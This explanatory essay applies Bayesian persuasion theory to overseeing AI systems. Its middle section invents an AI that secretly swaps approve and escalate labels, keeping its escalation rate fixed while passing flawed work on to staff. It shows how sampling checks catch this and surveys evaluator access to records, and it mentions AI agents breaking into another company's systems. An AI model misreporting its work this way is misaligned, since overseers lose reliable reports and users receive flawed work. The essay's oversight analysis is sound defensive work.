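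She can also pass the test with forecasts of 60% and 40%. She says 60% after two thirds of wet days and one third of dry days, and 40% otherwise. Wet and dry days are equally common, so it rains on 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the days for which she forecasts 60%. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would fail.

Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes with stable long-run frequencies, the sender can pass the test only by reporting honestly or by blending honest forecasts like this. If the penalty for failing is large enough, her best long-run payoff is what she would get under full commitment if the honest forecast were the state. They apply this to a financial platform that gains when users spend longer on its site. Users stay longer when the platform's forecasts leave them uncertain, but the platform also wants a reputation for precision. If the honest forecasts are 5% and 95%, it may do best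 to announce 15% in place of 5% and 85% in place of 95%, swapping the two announcements on one day in nine.

A calibration test thus prevents false claims but not vague ones. On the car lot, the seller passes if she reveals every car's quality, if she follows her best policy, or if she says every car has a 30% chance of being good. The buyer earns 0.3 per car in the first case and nothing in the other two.

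Passing the test does not prove that the sender knows anything. In the weather example, a forecaster who says 50% every day will pass in the long run. Jain and Perchet also cite a stronger result by Foster and Vohra (1998), who showed that someone who knows nothing about the process can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the process is.

The receiver also has to learn the outcomes. A car buyer learns the quality of only the cars he buys, unless he has some of the others inspected. Knowing the quality of the cars he buys is enough on this lot because he can work out the rest from the pass rate and the prior.

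### Extra tests that the receiver never sees

A sender can keep every promise about one test and still run others in secret. For example, drug companies must register some clinical trials in advance, but they can run further trials after a drug is approved, and they sometimes conceal or delay the results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that only 40.9% of the 4,209 trials legally required to report results met the one-year deadline.

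In this model, the sender publicly commits to a first experiment, and the receiver sees both its design and its result. The sender can then run more experiments in private and show him only the results she likes, though she can't fake any. Only she knows how many extra experiments she can run. Her payoff depends only on his action.

The donor in our earlier example fits this model. He gives a project 2 if he believes it is strong with probability at least 1/3, and 3 if the probability is at least 2/3. Suppose the charity gets no bonus for strong projects and only 20 projects in 100 are strong. With full commitment, the charity would recommend all the strong projects and 40 weak ones. The donor would give 2 to each recommended project, so the charity would earn an average of 1.2 across all 100 projects.

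Now suppose that for half of the projects the charity can secretly run a second evaluation, which shows for certain whether the project is strong. The charity publishes the result if the project is strong, because this raises the donation from 2 to 3, and otherwise says nothing. This removes about ten strong projects from the recommended group. Only ten of the 50 that remain are strong, so the donor gives them nothing.

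The charity can earn at most 1.05 per project in equilibrium, which we calculate from a formula that Dai and colleagues derive for examples like this one. It earns this if the donor gives 3 each to ten strong projects and five weak ones, and 2 each to the other ten strong projects and 20 other weak ones. The donor then gains 0.15 per project, but would gain nothing if the charity had full commitment.

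They call a belief, rather than a policy, non-credible if the sender would gain by proving a state that the belief still allows. The donor's belief of 1/3 is non-credible because the charity would gain by proving that a project is strong. Their main result applies when the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver's payoff is strictly supermodular. If the sender's best full-commitment experiment produces no non-credible beliefs, she can get her full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver thinks about how many extra experiments the sender can run. If it produces at least one, then for some probability distributions over that number, she falls short of that payoff by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium.

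The proof compares senders who can run different numbers of experiments. A sender with one extra experiment can copy the sender without it, then use the extra one to reveal the state and publish the result only if it helps her. If payoffs were close to those under full commitment, each extra experiment would therefore have to raise her payoff by some minimum amount. With enough possible numbers of experiments, all reasonably likely, her payoff would exceed the maximum possible.

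This problem does not arise for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Her best investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence or willing to convict, and she gains nothing from proving guilt to a judge who already convicts. The problem also disappears if the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run. For example, if he knows that she can run exactly two, she can prove that she is hiding nothing by running two uninformative ones and publishing both.

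The sender in this model can't mislabel cases, so message frequencies are not the issue. The charity must follow the design of its first evaluation and publish the result, and any further result it shows the donor is true. The donor can't see the evaluations the charity ran but didn't disclose, and counting the published results would not reveal them. In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues distinguish their sender from one who deviates without changing the message distribution.

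The donor could remove the temptation by ignoring any extra proof, but he would then give 2 to a project he knows is strong, and earn 2 from it instead of 3. In a similar model by Arieli and Stewart (2025), the receiver can disbelieve unexpected proof. Dai and colleagues point out that this is why the sender can obtain her full-commitment payoff in that model.

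## What can an overseer of AI systems learn from aggregate report statistics?

Suppose a company has an AI system that completes pieces of work, such as software changes, and marks each one "approve" or "escalate". Staff use the approved work as is and recheck the escalated work. The overseer sees only how often the system uses each label. In the theory's terms, the system is the sender, the overseer is the receiver, and the state is whether an item is sound or flawed.

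Lin and Liu wrote about schools, used-car sellers and credit rating agencies. The case below applies their theorems to an invented AI system, so it is not evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

### One escalation rate, three kinds of system

Suppose an AI system can identify the 300 flawed items in a set of 1,000, and its stated policy is to escalate exactly those 300. Whether it has an incentive to follow this policy depends on what it gains from escalating or not escalating an item.

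A system that values all approvals alike gets 1 for each item it approves. A system that values success gets 1 only if the approved item is sound. A system that avoids rechecks loses 1 for every flaw a recheck uncovers. A developer could accidentally create the recheck-avoiding system by lowering its score for each mistake reviewers found in its work.

Each system could secretly approve the 300 flawed items and escalate 300 sound ones in their place:

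| System | Gain from approving a sound item | Gain from approving a flawed item | Total under the stated policy | Total after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values approvals alike | 1 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| Values success | 1 | 0 | 700 | 400 |
| Avoids rechecks | 0 | 1 | −300 | 0 |

As the two-action test predicts, only the recheck-avoiding system gains from the exchange, because it alone gains more from approving flawed work than from approving sound work. The escalation rate stays at 30%, but 300 of the 700 approved items (43%) are now flawed, and staff spend all their rechecking time on sound work.

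The rate is still worth watching for the system that values approvals alike, which would approve all 1,000 items if nobody counted.

A real score could mix these elements. Suppose a system gains *s* for each approved item that is sound, loses *f* for each approved item that later fails, and loses *d* for each flaw that a recheck uncovers. Approving an item instead of escalating it then gains the system *s* if the item is sound and *d* − *f* if it is flawed. If nobody counts the labels, the system approves flawed work whenever *d* is greater than *f*. If it must escalate 300 items, it has to escalate a sound item for every flawed one it approves, so hiding a flaw benefits it only if *d* is greater than *f* + *s*. Counting labels therefore lets the developer raise the penalty for uncovered flaws from *f* to as much as *f* + *s* without giving the system a reason to hide them.

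### What checks of individual items add

Suppose the system exchanges only 30 pairs of labels. Then a tenth of the escalated items are sound, and 30 of the 700 approved items, or 4.3%, are flawed. The overseer picks 30 escalated items at random and has an expert examine them. Each has a 90% chance of being flawed, as its label implies, so the chance that the expert finds no wrong labels is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

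If the expert examined 30 approved items instead, the chance of missing the problem would be 27%. Every exchange puts one wrong label in each group, and wrong labels are easier to find in the smaller group. The next table treats each check as an independent draw:

| Pairs exchanged | Sound items among the escalated | Flawed items among the approved | 30 checks of escalated items miss it | 30 checks of approved items miss it |
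|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.4% | 74% | 88% |
| 30 | 10% | 4.3% | 4% | 27% |
| 150 | 50% | 21% | almost never | 0.07% |

Staff in this company already recheck every escalated item, so the overseer can ask them how many were sound instead of sampling those items.

He can then work out how many approved items are flawed, provided he knows how many flawed items there are in total. Let α be the share of approved items that are flawed and β the share of escalated items that are sound. The flawed items in the two groups must add up to 30% of the total:

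0.7α + 0.3(1 − β) = 0.3

This gives α = 3β/7. The label frequencies leave only one number undetermined here, so he can calculate either error rate from the other. If β is 10%, α is 4.3%, and if every escalated item is sound, α is 43%.

In practice the overseer may not know how many items are flawed. Suppose 400 are flawed instead of 300, and staff again find that 270 of the 300 escalated items are flawed. The other 130 flawed items were approved, which makes α almost 19%. Rechecking the escalated items gives the same result in both cases, so he also needs to check a random sample of approved items. If he checks 100 and finds no flaws, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of approved items are flawed.

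The overseer should collect both the frequency of each label and the error rate within it, with separate figures for different kinds of work. A 4.3% error rate among approved items could mean that 30 of 100 difficult items are flawed and none of the other 600 are.

These calculations assume that the checker always recognises wrong labels. If the checker recognises only half of them, 30 checks of the escalated items miss a 10% error rate 21% of the time, and the overseer needs about 62 checks to bring this back to 4%.

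Checkers can be unreliable in practice, especially when there is a lot to read. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

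### Where the model may not fit

In Lin and Liu's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants, but an overseer may not know what an AI system's training has led it to pursue. Suppose he loses 1 for each recheck and 5 for each flawed item he uses. He loses 300 if he follows honest labels, all from rechecks. If he follows labels that the recheck-avoiding system has swapped, he loses 1,800, with 300 from rechecks and 1,500 from flawed items. If he rechecks everything, he loses 1,000. He should follow the labels only if he thinks the chance that they come from a recheck-avoiding system is below about 47%.

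If he were sure he faced such a system, he would ignore its labels and recheck everything. He gains more from accepting sound work than flawed work, while the system gains more when he accepts flawed work, so by Proposition 1 it cannot credibly tell him anything useful. The 43% figure therefore applies to an overseer who trusts the labels because the escalation rate looks right, not to one who responds optimally, as in the theory. People who read a dashboard may well trust the labels for this reason, particularly if other staff do the rechecking and nobody passes on the results.

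A system can also make mistakes without acting strategically. One that mislabels a tenth of the sound items and a tenth of the flawed ones will escalate 70 sound items and 270 flawed ones, raising its escalation rate to 34%. The overseer can take the higher rate as a hint that the system is making errors. But a system that mistakenly escalates 30 sound items and approves 30 flawed ones produces the same figures as one that deliberately exchanges 30 pairs. Whatever the cause, the overseer can use the error rates to judge how far to rely on each label, but not whether changing the system's score would reduce the errors.

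This makes strict rules wasteful. Suppose the overseer randomly checks 30 escalated items and rechecks the whole batch if at least one is sound. The recheck-avoiding system can then gain less than 4 points per batch on average, compared with 300 if he makes no checks. But if 2% of the items an honest system escalates are sound ones escalated by mistake, the same rule makes him needlessly recheck 45% of its batches.

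The model also assumes that one sender chooses the labels for all the cases together. An AI system may instead handle each case in a separate session, with no memory of the others. It could then keep the rate at 30% only if training had given it a rule that produced this rate on average. A developer could arrive at such a rule by choosing among versions of the system by their average score and escalation rate, even if no session has information about the quota or plans around it. The theory would then describe which rule this selection favours.

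### Do language models act as strategic senders?

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested language models in a setting based on Bayesian persuasion. One model argued for a claim on a debated topic, and another model gave its stance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Cheng and You took 475 test cases from four collections of debates and arguments. They compared a single message with three rounds of conversation and measured how far the receiving model moved towards the claim.

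The receiving model here is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Sender | Average gain in one round | Average gain in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |

They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,700 cases, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards the claim. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. When the trained model faced a different receiver, Mistral-7B, one version gained 1.67, compared with 1.34 before training. This is some evidence that scoring a model on the receiver's response changes how it reports, an effect the recheck-avoiding system depends on.

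But the experiment doesn't test credibility. The sender's score depends only on the receiver's final stance, so swapping messages between cases could never raise it. The sender also didn't have to keep any message at a fixed frequency. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to the gains with newer models.

The receivers also differed more than we would expect from the theory if they all responded optimally. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points and Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers and may make incoherent judgments or not fully pursue their goals. But they also asked 45 people to judge the receiver's decisions in 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that Llama's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable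 amounts.

A direct test would give a model a batch of work with known flaws, require it to escalate 30% of the items, and vary only how the model is scored. One score would deduct points for flaws that a recheck uncovers, and the other would award points for success. If the model responds strategically, it should approve flawed work and escalate sound work much more often under the first score. Its errors under the second would give a baseline for honest mistakes.

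### Who may look at individual records?

An outside overseer can check error rates only if the developer lets him see individual cases. Illinois partly addresses this with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of developers, and that it applies to those that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year.

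The audits begin in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the auditor's right to see reasonably necessary material, while large developers' public reports must contain summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Auditors can therefore see more than summaries, but they may have to argue that individual records are necessary. They could cite the approve-or-escalate case, in which no count of labels can show whether the approved work is sound. However, the audit checks compliance with the Illinois law, so it may never cover a particular system's labels.

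Companies have also made voluntary promises. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published in September, Anthropic promised to have evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to follow models through training and speak directly to staff. It also said that no standards yet existed for what information such evaluators should see. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise that month, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme OpenAI announced in November falls far short of it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

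OpenAI's programme does include some individual records. The blogger thezvi quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For the company's largest reinforcement learning run, METR will get records of what the model did during training and testing, and of what OpenAI's monitors reported. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches, so it can look at unflagged cases as well as flagged ones.

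Apollo Research, another evaluator, will get selected models, relevant training data, evaluation results and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. The flagged behaviour corresponds to the escalated items in our case. It can show how many alarms are false, but not how much bad behaviour the monitors missed, unless someone knows how much there was in total. Apollo will also have access to the monitoring systems and can run its own tests, so it could test the monitors on known cases of bad behaviour and count how many they miss. The result would apply to real use only to the extent that the test cases resembled real use.

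Who picks the cases also matters. If the developer chose 30 escalated items for the overseer to check and all of them were flawed, he would learn little about the other 270. The choice of interviewees matters for the same reason. thezvi reports that the terms limit whom the assessors can talk to, and they have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

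GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of internal AI use that cover the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions. Transcripts can show what a system did in one case, but estimating how often it does the same thing requires a random sample.

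Even when evaluators see individual records, the public usually sees only their summary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the full text. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion if it is confidential, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

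The evaluator is then a sender too, and the public is the receiver. McDermott notes that the Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers asked for the same rule for embedded evaluators, and said these evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies. A flat fee removes one reason to bias the findings, but an evaluator may still hope a favourable report will bring more work. When an auditor issues one report a year on one developer, readers can't use report frequencies to restrain the auditor, so they have to judge the report by its evidence. For a system that labels its own work, the report could give the error rate within each label, the number of items checked and who selected them, without publishing any individual records.
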